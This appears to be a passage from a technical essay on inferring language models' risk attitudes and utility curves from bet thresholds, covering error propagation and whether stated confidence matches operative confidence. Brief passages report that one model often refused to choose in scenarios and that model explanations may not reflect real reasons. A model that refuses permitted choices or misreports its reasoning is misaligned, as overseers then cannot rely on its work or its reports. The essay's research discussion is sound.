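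Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models simply calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. Results from the older GPT models support this explanation. Those models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure sums at once and when they could write out their reasoning before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the models saw the contracts one at a time and could not reason before answering, so the format may explain some of their risk aversion.

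Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5 was the main one whose certainty equivalent depended on whether the sure sums appeared together or separately. It moved by up to 1.46 tokens, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not move. Some models' choices also depended on who would receive the tokens.

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
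| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

In the coding experiment, the prompt told the model that it would earn the money itself. If Opus 5 behaved there as it did with tokens, a prompt in which a human client bears the losses would give higher thresholds and a more curved utility function.

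Llama 4 Maverick was slightly risk seeking when it chose for itself, and close to risk neutral in gambles over dollars. Barkan and colleagues found risk aversion in every model they tested, including Llama 4 models. The most likely reason for the difference is that the coding contracts include advice to be careful and depend on the model's opinion of its own abilities, while the gambles do neither.

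Mikaelson and colleagues also raised the gamble's expected value in steps from $10 to $10 million, with outcomes 50% above and below the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. The share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would give up 13.4% at every scale. The two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout.

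These figures show that the 2026 models do not have the kind of utility function that a constant threshold implies. An agent that always requires 60% for a $1 bet would give up 33% of the $10 gamble's expected value. At $1,000 it would give up almost 50%, the most any agent could, because the worse outcome is only 50% below the average. The thresholds of the older models may have been constant between −$2 and $8, but a curve fitted over a ten-dollar range is weak evidence of behaviour at larger stakes.

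In more realistic scenarios, a model may refuse to gamble for reasons unrelated to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between two sets of rules for an AI system. Under the first, the system may make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review. Under the second, it has an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the certain 14, although the average under the other rules is 45. Its stated reasons were that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that human oversight catches its errors. An observer who assumed that more autonomy is always better would calculate a very high risk aversion from this choice. That assumption is wrong if the explanation is accurate, but Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not give a model's real reasons. The threshold method similarly assumes that u increases with profit.

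Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios, while most of the other models were close to neutral. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more risk averse and often refused to choose.

### Portfolios and the position of an option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. Their models chose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ in per cent, and answered with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assumed the utility function x − βx², whose expected value is

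V = μ − β · (σ² + μ²),

so a positive β means risk aversion. A language model gives every possible next word a numerical score and picks words with high scores more often. For seven models with published weights, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of the letters A and B directly. They took the difference between the two scores to be proportional to the difference in V, which gives a measure of how strongly the model prefers one portfolio. For the other five they estimated the same quantity from repeated choices.

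The estimates of β range from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. If β is below 0.0057, a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has a higher V than one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. Eight of the twelve models should therefore prefer the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o, Gemma 2, the smaller Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 should prefer the safer one. The assumed function is flawed at the upper end of the range of β because it reaches its maximum at a return of 1/(2β). For Ministral 3, any return above about 44% would count as worse than 44%. Portfolios with standard deviations of up to 55% will often return more than that, so part of the measured risk aversion may be a product of the formula.

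The models again had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning, and most were older than the ones that Mikaelson and colleagues found to be nearly risk neutral. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B, which was risk neutral in gambles over tokens and dollars but mildly risk averse with portfolios, so even one model's risk attitude can differ between tests.

The models' rankings were mostly consistent. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model always preferred it, and circular preferences were rare. The strength of the preferences was much less stable. When the two portfolios were identical, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 picked the same letter almost every time. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from their estimates by presenting every pair twice, with the letters swapped, and averaging. Adding a third portfolio worse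 than both should not affect the choice between the original two, but it typically changed the odds of that choice by a factor of about fifteen for Gemma 4 and only 1.2 for the smaller Llama 3.1.

Buchanan and Foster note that such shifts affect the model's choice only when it is close to indifferent. The threshold method relies on exactly those choices. Suppose that a risk-neutral model is reluctant to answer YES, for whatever reason, and that the logarithm of its odds of accepting a unit bet at confidence p is

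10 · (2p − 1) − 2.

The last term raises the model's threshold for accepting from 50% to 60%, and the recursion turns this bias against the word YES into a curved utility function. Barkan and colleagues could not swap the labels as Buchanan and Foster did, because YES and NO have fixed meanings. But they could have asked the model half of the time whether it would decline the contract, so that the same bias would push the threshold in the opposite direction.

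Buchanan and Foster also changed a model's attitude to risk by further training the smaller Llama 3.1 to follow V with a chosen β. They did this once with β = 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and once with β = 0.0045. In both cases the model's choices closely matched the target.

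## How errors grow along the chain and how to check the result

The recursion needs an exact threshold at each level of wealth, but an observer sees only acceptances and refusals, so every estimated threshold has some error. Each utility step is a multiple of the one before, so that error carries over to all later steps.

### Estimating a threshold from yes and no

Suppose an agent reports its confidence in multiples of five percentage points and never contradicts itself. At some level of wealth, it declines every bet at 60% or less and accepts every bet at 65% or more. The threshold could lie anywhere between those figures, and further decisions would not narrow the gap, so the next utility step is between 0.54 and 0.67 times the last one.

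Most people contradict themselves. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's risky choices are consistent only about 75–85% of the time. No cut-off then perfectly separates the bets a person accepts from those they decline. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, point out that counting every inconsistency as indifference would make people indifferent almost everywhere. They instead treat a person as indifferent between two options when the person chooses each half of the time, a rule Mosteller and Nogee had already used to test von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Under this rule, the threshold for a unit bet is the stated confidence at which the agent accepts half of the offers.

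The simplest estimator is the cut-off that classifies the most decisions correctly. Barkan and colleagues used this method, which economists call the maximum score estimator. Its only assumption about the noise is that the agent accepts more than half of the bets above the threshold and fewer than half of those below it. But its error shrinks slowly, in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of decisions, so halving the error takes eight times as many decisions.

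Another approach is to fit a smooth curve to the share of bets that the agent accepts at each confidence level and find where it crosses 50%. Perception researchers estimate thresholds similarly, and *The psychometric function* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) describes how to fit such curves by maximum likelihood and test whether they fit. Suppose an agent's log odds of accepting are 20 · (p − 0.6), where p is its stated confidence. At 70% confidence it accepts 88% of bets, and it would make the same choice twice about 79% of the time. If its stated confidences are spread evenly between 30% and 90%, roughly 34 decisions give a standard error of three percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many decisions. In the coding experiment, a model that accepted every contract would make fewer than 34 decisions at each wealth level above 5 or below −5. The method's weakness is that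 it assumes the curve's shape, so a few careless refusals at 95% confidence can shift the estimated threshold.

An observer who can set the probability of winning can also search for the threshold by bisection. If the agent declines at 50%, the next question is at 75%, and each answer halves the remaining interval. Seven answers narrow it to less than one percentage point. *The Utility of Reliability and Survival* (2009) calls this kind of questioning cumbersome because indifference points are hard to home in on, and warns that people may answer inconsistently. According to *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026), a wrong answer in a related procedure can exclude the true utility function from all later stages. The agent with the fitted curve above accepts 12% of bets at 50% confidence. If it accepts the first question, all later questions are below 50%, and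 the search can't reach the true threshold of 60%.

Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, reduced this risk by approaching the indifference point from both sides. Economics students compared treatments that offered different numbers of years of life. They raised one of the numbers from a low value and lowered it from a high one until they found it hard to choose, then picked the most evenly balanced value in that range. When they answered some of the questions again two weeks later, their answers were on average a third of a year higher. This method is harder to use for bets on an agent's own abilities, because the observer cannot set the agent's confidence and would need a stock of tasks on which the agent has already stated it.

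*Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt) stresses that methods for measuring preferences differ in both random noise and bias, and that the best method depends on the relative size of the two. In a chain, bias does much more damage than noise.

### Random errors and constant bias

Taking logarithms turns the recursion into a sum:

ln d(w+1) = ln d(w) + ln[(1 − p_T(w)) / p_T(w)].

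The last term changes at a rate of −1/(p(1 − p)) as the threshold p changes. If the estimate of one threshold is too high by a small amount e, the logarithm of the next utility step is therefore too low by about

e / (p(1 − p)).

An error in one threshold changes the next utility step, and every later step is a multiple of that one, so they are all off by the same factor. If the true threshold is 60%, measuring it 0.03 too high makes these steps about 12% too small. At 90%, the same error makes them about a third too small, so utility is harder to measure accurately for very cautious agents.

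When several thresholds contain errors, the shifts add up. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of thresholds, while the total from a constant bias grows in proportion to that number. The table shows both cases for an agent whose true threshold is 60% everywhere.

| Thresholds used so far | Typical factor, independent errors of 0.03 | Factor, constant bias of 0.05 |
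|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 2.35 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 5.52 |

After eight thresholds, the true utility step is 0.039, but an observer who puts every threshold at 65% calculates 0.007. This error can arise when several cut-offs classify the decisions equally well. If an agent declines at 60% and accepts at 65% at every level, an observer who always puts the threshold at 65% calculates an eighth new step 5.5 times smaller than one who always puts it at 60%.

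Above zero, the errors affect the utilities themselves less, because the later steps are small. The bias of 0.05 lowers u(9) from 2.92 to 2.16. With independent errors of 0.03 instead, the standard error of u(9) is about 0.31, and 58% of the variance comes from the threshold at a wealth of 1. An observer with a limited number of questions should therefore ask more of them near the starting point. Below zero, the steps grow, and the same bias changes u(−8) from −74 to −304.

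Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, analysed a similar problem in the trade-off method, in which each answer supplies the starting point for the next question. The method produces a series of outcomes that are equally spaced in utility. Blavatskyy assumed that each answer contains an independent random error. If the observer fixes the utilities of the first and last outcomes, the variance of the outcome i steps along a series of n steps is proportional to

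i · (1 − i/n).

The middle of the series is therefore the least certain part, contrary to an earlier conjecture that the errors grow towards the end. In a series of eight steps, the standard error at the midpoint is about 1.5 times the standard error one step from either end.

Fixing the utility at both ends of a unit-bet chain also hides the error there, but it doesn't improve any prediction. If an agent's true threshold is 60% at every wealth level, then at a wealth of 0 it should stake eight units only if its confidence exceeds 96.2%. An observer who estimates every threshold at 65% predicts 99.3%. The predicted odds are 142 to 1 instead of 26 to 1, again a factor of 5.5, and this factor is the same on every utility scale.

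Errors grow less in shorter chains. When a person matches each outcome directly with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, an error affects only that outcome's utility. For a long list of outcomes, Blavatskyy's least-error procedure first finds the outcome halfway in utility between the two extremes, then the midpoint of each half, and so on. Dividing the scale into eight steps takes three rounds of questions, so errors pass through at most three answers instead of eight. The claim that this procedure minimizes error assumes that people make their smallest errors when they name a sure sum that matches a gamble, for which Blavatskyy had only indirect evidence.

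Bleichrodt and Pinto measured utilities with the trade-off method, used them to calculate how much weight people give to probabilities, and then simulated how errors would propagate. In 1,000 runs they added random errors of 5% to the utility differences that people perceived, and in another 1,000 they added them to the answers that people reported. The errors in the weights were below 1% in the first simulation and between 1.1% and 4.8% in the second, so they concluded that propagation was not a problem in their data. This gives little reassurance about a long chain of thresholds. Each of their weights is a ratio of a few utility differences that share a term, so some of the error cancels. The reported errors are also for the whole group's weights, and pooling people averages out much of the noise in individual answers.

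### Bets that can contradict the curve

A utility curve can always be fitted exactly to a chain of unit-bet thresholds, so the chain cannot contradict expected utility theory. In the worked example, a larger bet whose outcomes lie between −3 and 3 adds an equation without adding an unknown, so the curve predicts its threshold in advance.

| Extra bet | Wealth after a loss or a win | Predicted threshold |
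|---|---|---|
| Two units at a wealth of −1 | −3 or 1 | 84.8% |
| Two units at a wealth of 0 | −2 or 2 | 75% |
| Two units at a wealth of 1 | −1 or 3 | 67.3% |
| Three units at a wealth of 0 | −3 or 3 | 87.5% |

Errors in the measured thresholds carry over to the prediction. If each unit-bet threshold has an independent standard error of 0.03, the predicted two-unit threshold of 75% has a standard error of about 0.031. If the observer also measures the two-unit threshold with a standard error of 0.03, the difference between the measured and predicted values has a standard error of about 0.043. A measured threshold of 80% would then be compatible with the curve, but one of 90% would be strong evidence against it.

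Larger bets can also distinguish a curved utility function from a general reluctance to bet. Suppose an agent is risk neutral except that it demands ten extra percentage points of confidence before it accepts a bet of any size. All its unit-bet thresholds are 60%, so the chain gives a strongly curved function. That function predicts thresholds of 69% for a two-unit bet, 77% for three units and 96% for eight, but the agent would accept all of them at just over 60%.

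The steepness of the fitted acceptance curves provides another check, without new bets. Chen and Liu assume that the noise in an agent's choices has the same scale for every gamble. If so, the steepness of the acceptance curve at wealth w should be proportional to u(w+1) − u(w−1), the difference in utility between winning and losing. In the worked example, this difference is 14 at a wealth of −2 and 2.5 at a wealth of 0, so the curve should be 5.6 times as steep at −2. If the two curves were equally steep, either the utility function or the assumption about noise would be wrong.

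Suppes and Walsh (1957), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, used one set of bets to estimate utilities and another to test them. Eight sailors chose between pairs of even-chance bets involving sums from a loss of 39 cents to a gain of 42 cents. With 35 pairs and only six utility steps to estimate, the choices could conflict, and usually did. Suppes and Walsh measured the conflict by the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the utility differences on the favoured side to make all the choices fit. This factor ranged from 1.0, for a perfectly consistent sailor, to 1.9.

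They then used each sailor's utility curve to predict 70 new choices. Across all eight sailors, the curves made 304 correct predictions and 224 wrong ones, and gave the two options equal utility in 32 cases. Predictions based on expected money were right 257 times and wrong 191 times, with 112 ties. Excluding ties, the curves were right about 58% of the time, compared with 57% for expected money, so they were hardly more accurate but tied less often. The test could also show which individual curves were useful. For one sailor, the curve correctly predicted 61 choices, while expected money predicted only 31. For another, the curve was wrong more often than right.

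If extra bets conflict with the chain by no more than the noise would explain, an observer can fit all the decisions together. Chen and Liu do this by maximum likelihood, estimating the whole utility function and the size of the noise at once. No single threshold then determines all the later steps. But they require the function to be concave, so their method is unsuitable for finding out whether the agent is risk averse.

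More data does not always lead to the right function, even if that function is unique. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) note that estimates can fit larger and larger sets of choices without approaching the function that produced them. They prove that recovery is possible when outcomes are sums of money and the agent always prefers more, and extend the result to agents that make random mistakes.

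### Uncertainty by resampling

An observer can estimate the uncertainty in the whole curve by resampling, also called bootstrapping. In the coding experiment, this would mean drawing 512 conversations at random from the original 512, with repeats allowed, then estimating the thresholds and running the chain again. Doing this a thousand times gives a thousand utility curves, and the middle 95% of the values at each wealth level form an uncertainty band. The observer should draw whole conversations because the decisions within each one are related. Some samples will break the chain because they contain only acceptances or only refusals at some level, so the observer should also report how often this happens.

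Ordinary resampling is unreliable if the thresholds are the cut-offs that best classify the choices. Abrevaya and Huang (2005), in *On the Bootstrap of the Maximum Score Estimator*, proved that it does not correctly estimate the distribution of this type of estimator, even in large samples. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2011) solved the problem by generating new data from a smoothed model of the choices, and Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020) solved it by changing the function that the resampled estimator maximises. Using the 50% point of a fitted curve as the threshold avoids this problem. Wichmann and Hill recommend resampling for such curves because the traditional formulas for standard errors can be unreliable in small samples.

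For the agent with 60% thresholds and independent errors of 0.03, the 95% band for the utility step after eight thresholds runs from half to double the step's true size. Barkan and colleagues describe error bars for classification accuracy but not for the utility functions or the estimates of risk aversion. Resampling would show the random error in their curves but not a constant bias, which would shift every resampled curve in the same direction. Detecting the bias would take bets with larger stakes.

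## Whether the stated confidence is the one the agent acts on

The recursion puts the agent's stated confidence into an equation that holds for its operative confidence, the probability that guides its decisions. If the two differ, the recursion can produce a utility function that is smooth and increasing but wrong, and further unit bets will not reveal the error.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose that an agent states 80% on tasks that it completes only half the time, and decides as if its chance were 80%. It will accept many poor bets because it is overconfident. But expected utility theory weighs outcomes by the agent's own probabilities, however mistaken they are. If the agent is indifferent at 60%, the indifference equation holds at 60%, and the chain gives the right utility function. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in every model is therefore no reason by itself to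 distrust the recovered curves.

Suppose a risk-neutral agent always states a confidence 15 percentage points higher than the one it acts on. It accepts a unit bet when the confidence it acts on exceeds 50%, so its stated confidence must exceed 65%. An observer who relies on the stated confidence records a threshold of 0.65 at every level of wealth and infers that each utility step is 0.35/0.65, or 0.538, times the one before.

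| Wealth | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Recovered utility | −11.71 | −5.31 | −1.86 | 0 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.83 |

The recovered curve has an absolute risk aversion of about 0.6 everywhere, although the agent is risk-neutral. The curve also levels off below 2.17, so the observer would predict that the agent would refuse to risk two units on a coin flip for any prize. If the agent treats a fair coin as fair, it would accept whenever the prize is more than two units.

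A risk-neutral agent that acts on a threshold of 50% but understates its confidence by 15 points has a recorded threshold of 35% and appears to seek risk. A cautious agent that acts on a threshold of 65% would look risk neutral if it understated its confidence by the same amount. Only the gap between stated and actual confidence at the threshold matters, so the utility curve is still correct if the agent exaggerates when it is nearly certain but reports accurately around its threshold.

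### Why unit bets cannot separate belief from utility

A recorded threshold of 65% fits both a risk-neutral agent that overstates its confidence and an agent that states its confidence accurately but has a curved utility function. Both accept every unit bet when their stated confidence is above 65% and decline every one when it is below, so they make the same choices.

The same ambiguity affects any chain. Suppose that the agent's stated odds are always k times its operative odds. With k = 1.857, an operative confidence of 50% becomes a stated confidence of 65%. At the threshold, the observer calculates a factor that is 1/k times the true one, and each level of wealth repeats the error. If d(w) is the true utility step, the recovered step is

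d(w) / k^(w−1).

Every positive k gives an increasing function that fits the same unit-bet decisions. For an agent with exponential utility, the distortion adds ln k (here 0.62) to its risk aversion.

Larger stakes can help distinguish the accurate agent with the curved utility function from the agent that overstates its confidence. For a bet of two units either way, the first needs 77.5% confidence, while the second still accepts at 65%. This test works only if the size of the exaggeration does not depend on the stakes. It also assumes that a unit of wealth is worth the same to the agent whether it succeeds or fails at the task.

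State-dependent utility breaks the second assumption. A student who bets on passing an exam, for example, might need the money more if she fails. Let P be her probability of passing, and let u_S and u_F be her utility functions after a pass and a fail. An option that leaves her with x if she passes and y if she fails has an expected utility of

P · u_S(x) + (1 − P) · u_F(y).

Take any other probability Q strictly between 0 and 1, and define

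v_S(x) = (P/Q) · u_S(x) and v_F(y) = [(1 − P)/(1 − Q)] · u_F(y).

Then Q · v_S(x) + (1 − Q) · v_F(y) equals her expected utility for every x and y, so an agent with belief Q and utilities v_S and v_F ranks all bets on the exam as she does. For example, a risk-neutral agent that believes its chance of passing is 50% bets like one that believes its chance is 65% and values money 1.86 times as much after a failure as after a success.

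This is the general obstacle to identifying belief and utility together, and the methods that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage proposed for inferring probabilities from bets all face it. Savage's theorem picks out a single probability function only by pairing it with a utility function that is the same in every state. Whitmeyer's reply to Rabin relies on the same freedom to vary belief and utility together.

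Stated confidence seems to offer a solution, because it is evidence about belief that does not come from bets. The philosopher Elliott takes a similar approach in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*. He observes that nothing in Savage's theorem guarantees that its probabilities measure the agent's confidence, so he treats confidence as a separate fact about the agent. He then links it to choice with an axiom stating that when two bets offer the same prizes, the agent prefers the one on the event it is more confident in.

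An observer could test that axiom by offering a language model two contracts with equal stakes and checking whether it takes the one on which it states the higher confidence. But an agent that adds 15 points to every estimate would also pass, because the order stays the same. Elliott gives an example of two agents that rank all events identically but assign them different probabilities. One assigns three possible states probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the other assigns them 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. One unit of utility in the second state is worth two units in the third to the first agent, but three to the other. The recursion needs the probabilities themselves, which a test of order cannot check.

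### Correcting a stated probability

Economists face a related problem when they pay people to state probabilities. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person who states a probability r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. A risk-neutral person who believes the probability is p earns the most on average by stating r = p. A risk-averse person does better to shade her answer towards 50%, which makes the two payments more equal. If U is her utility for the payment, her best answer satisfies

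p/(1 − p) = [r/(1 − r)] · [U'(1 − r²) / U'(1 − (1 − r)²)].

An observer who knows an agent's utility function U can calculate the probability the agent believes, p, from the probability the agent states, r. Offerman and colleagues do this in their algebraic appendix for a utility function with slope 0.26 · x^(−1.26). With that function, someone who states 60% believes 68%, and someone who states 80% believes 93%.

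Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, showed how to make the correction without assuming that people maximise expected utility. They first asked participants about events with known odds. If a person states 60% for an event whose probability is 68%, the observer can apply the same correction to events whose odds nobody knows. If she then states 60% that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 (an example from the instructions to participants), the observer takes her belief to be 68%.

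The correction needs a separate set of questions for each person, and it fails where several beliefs lead to the same answer. In the 2009 experiment, participants stated exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, when they should have done so in 5%, so an answer of 50% could stand for a range of beliefs.

A correction measured on coins and dice would also do little for the coding experiment. Barkan and colleagues did not reward the models for accurate percentages, so the models had no financial reason to distort them. The correction would also miss a model's exaggeration of its ability to write Python, because such a model will probably still state 50% for a coin it knows is fair.

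Another option is to measure the operative confidence from choices. Offer the agent either the contract or a lottery that wins one unit with a known probability x and loses one otherwise. If q is the agent's operative confidence in the contract, it is indifferent when

x · u(w+1) + (1 − x) · u(w−1) = q · u(w+1) + (1 − q) · u(w−1),

so x = q for any increasing u. The agent's attitude to risk cancels out because both options have the same two outcomes. For the risk-neutral agent that states 15 points too much, the matching lottery at the threshold has a 50% chance of winning, and the chain returns a straight line.

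This method has its own weakness, because people may enjoy betting on themselves. In a common version, a person states the lowest chance of winning at which she would prefer a lottery to betting on herself. A random draw then sets the lottery's chance of winning, and she gets the lottery if that chance is higher than the one she stated. Otherwise she bets on herself, so stating a higher number makes that bet more likely. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, found that their subjects stated beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones to improve their chances of betting on themselves. Non-monetary motives accounted for at least 68% of what would normally be taken for overconfidence.

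The exaggerated number can still be the right one for the recursion. Suppose that a risk-neutral person values betting on herself as much as an extra 0.2 units of wealth. She accepts a unit bet when 2q − 1 + 0.2 > 0, that is, when her belief q exceeds 40%. In the matching task, she is indifferent when 2x − 1 = 2q − 1 + 0.2, so she states x = q + 0.1. At the threshold, she therefore states 50%. Using her true belief there would make her look risk seeking, while using her stated belief correctly gives a linear utility function. The exaggeration cancels the pleasure of betting on herself because both come from the same preference.

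### What accurate prediction proves

Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's self-reported confidence may differ from a "true confidence" that guides its decisions. They cite as evidence against this that stated confidence predicts the decisions well and makes them look approximately rational. The apparent rationality adds little evidence, since some increasing utility function fits any set of unit-bet thresholds between 0 and 1.

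The predictive accuracy is better evidence, but it depends only on the order of the stated numbers. Adding 15 points to every percentage a model stated would raise the best cut-off by 15 points without changing how many decisions it classifies correctly. Any other distortion that preserves the order would also leave the accuracy unchanged. High accuracy therefore shows that a threshold exists in the stated confidence, but the shape of the utility function depends on where that threshold lies in the confidence the model acts on.

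### Penalties that barely change the decision

If stated confidence guides a model's decisions, the model should demand more of it when a mistake costs more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a framework called RiskEval. A model could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost λ points, a penalty stated in the prompt. A risk-neutral agent answers only if its confidence is at least

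λ / (1 + λ).

This threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

The models' stated confidence and rate of abstention changed little across this range of penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models answered almost everything even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

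For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% on these questions, but only 19% of its decisions matched the rational rule for its stated confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning stated 76% on average and matched the rule 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions with the ones the rule gives for their stated confidences. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.69 to nearly zero, and all ten models improved. The stated confidences therefore contained useful information that the models had not used in their decisions.

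No utility function over wealth can produce a threshold that ignores the penalty. By the formula for unequal stakes, an agent that can win one unit or lose λ has threshold odds of

[u(w) − u(w−λ)] / [u(w+1) − u(w)].

The denominator does not depend on λ, and the numerator grows with λ whenever u is increasing. If the threshold were the same for penalties of 0.1 and 100, then u(w − 0.1) would equal u(w − 100), so the agent would be indifferent between losing 0.1 units and losing 100. For a risk-averse agent, the odds at the threshold must be at least a thousand times as high for the larger penalty.

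A model can answer at a constant rate even if its threshold changes. If it were 99.5% confident of everything, it would rightly answer every question even at a penalty of 100. Wang and colleagues accept that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than the one it states. But if this explains GPT-5-nano's decisions, and the model was risk-neutral, it would have been more than 99% confident in nearly every answer while stating about 51% on average. In that case, its stated confidence is almost no guide to the confidence it acted on. The other possibility is that the penalty had little effect on its decisions, perhaps because the points had no consequences or because training favours answering. Its utility would then depend on something other than points. Under either explanation, a curve calculated from its stated thresholds would not describe how it values points.

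The models in the coding experiment declined contracts, and some models did so often. But every contract had the same stakes, and a model could follow the prompt's advice to be careful by using the same cut-off regardless of the stakes. The table compares such a model with the two agents from the earlier example, all starting at a wealth of 0.

| Bet | Accurate agent, curved utility | Risk-neutral agent, states 15 points too much | Fixed cut-off at 65% |
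|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 or lose 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Win 2 or lose 2 | 77.5% | 65% | 65% |
| Win 1 or lose 2 | 84.1% | 81.7% | 65% |
| Win 2 or lose 1 | 54.7% | 48.3% | 65% |

Unit bets cannot distinguish the three agents. Doubling both stakes separates only the agent with the curved utility function from the others, and unequal stakes are needed to identify the agent with the fixed cut-off. Someone repeating the coding experiment could vary the fee and the penalty between contracts to tell the agents apart.

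### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence could also predict decisions well because it partly expresses the decision. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to abstain or to commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see.

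Kumaran measured how well stated confidence separated committed answers from abandoned ones, and correct answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen committed (or correct) answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen abandoned (or wrong) one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence scored on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. The probability that the model assigned to its chosen option when it answered did not score higher for commitment than for correctness.

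This difference could arise mechanically. If a model commits whenever its rough estimate of being right passes a threshold, that estimate will predict commitment better than correctness, because it determines whether the model commits but only roughly indicates whether the model is right. To rule this out, Kumaran took four models that answered without reasoning first and removed from their stated confidence the part that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted commitment in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median score of 0.64. Its median score for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance, so it does not look like extra evidence about the answer.

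The threshold method needs the confidence the agent acts on, which can be badly wrong about the world, so a failure to track correctness is harmless in itself. Kumaran does not deny that the stated number is a kind of confidence, and his results support using it as a guide to behaviour, as Barkan and colleagues did. But the results make it harder to read the number as a belief the model held before deciding. If the number partly expresses how ready the model is to go ahead, it already contains some of the caution that the recursion is supposed to measure.

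Suppose an agent bets only when its belief is at least 70%, but states its readiness to bet instead of its belief, using 50% for the point of indifference. The observer then records a threshold of 50% and concludes that the agent is risk neutral. The observer would conclude the same if the real threshold were 60% or 90%. If the stated number is the average of belief and readiness, the 70% threshold appears as 60%, so the observer sees half of the agent's caution.

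The error can also go the other way. If a model has learned to report 80% confidence when it is barely willing to proceed, its recorded threshold will be close to 80% at every level of wealth, whatever its utility function. That would look like strong, constant risk aversion, and could explain why most models' estimates in the coding experiment were roughly constant outside deep debt. An exponential utility function would explain this equally well, but neither explains why the estimates dropped in deep debt.

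It is unclear how far Kumaran's results apply to the coding contracts, because his models gave their confidence after answering, while those of Barkan and colleagues gave it before writing any code. In Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, Kumaran could predict the later decision from the internal state just after the answer with a score of 0.94, compared with only 0.68 from the state just before it. Readiness to commit therefore seems to form mostly after the model has an answer. On the other hand, the percentage and the decision in the coding experiment came in a one-line reply, so they had more opportunity to influence each other than in Kumaran's separate stages.

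Kumaran also tested whether the link is causal. He found the direction in Gemma 4's internal activity that distinguished high from low stated confidence, removed the component it shared with the option probabilities, and pushed the model along the remainder while it was deciding. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because it already abstained on only about 15% of questions. So a signal specific to stated confidence influences the decision, but the experiment does not show that this signal is a probability.

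Raising the penalty for failure would help distinguish an agent's belief that it can do a task from its readiness to attempt it, because the belief should stay the same while the readiness should fall. In RiskEval the stated confidence did stay the same, but so did the decisions, so readiness may not have changed either. A test would be more informative with a model that declines more contracts as the penalty rises. If that model's stated confidence on the same tasks also falls, the confidence doesn't reflect belief alone, and thresholds measured from it will give a wrong estimate of the model's aversion to risk.

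## When expected utility of wealth is not what the agent maximises

The recursion can go wrong even if the agent acts on exactly the confidence it states. It assumes that the agent cares only about its total wealth and weighs each outcome by its probability. An agent that violates either assumption still has thresholds, and the recursion still turns them into an increasing function. Nearly all the agents in the examples below value money in proportion to its amount, so a method that measured this correctly would return a straight line for them.

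### Losses that count double

An agent is loss averse if it judges outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Suppose that the reference point is always the agent's present wealth and that losses count double. The agent is then indifferent to a unit bet when

p · 1 = (1 − p) · 2,

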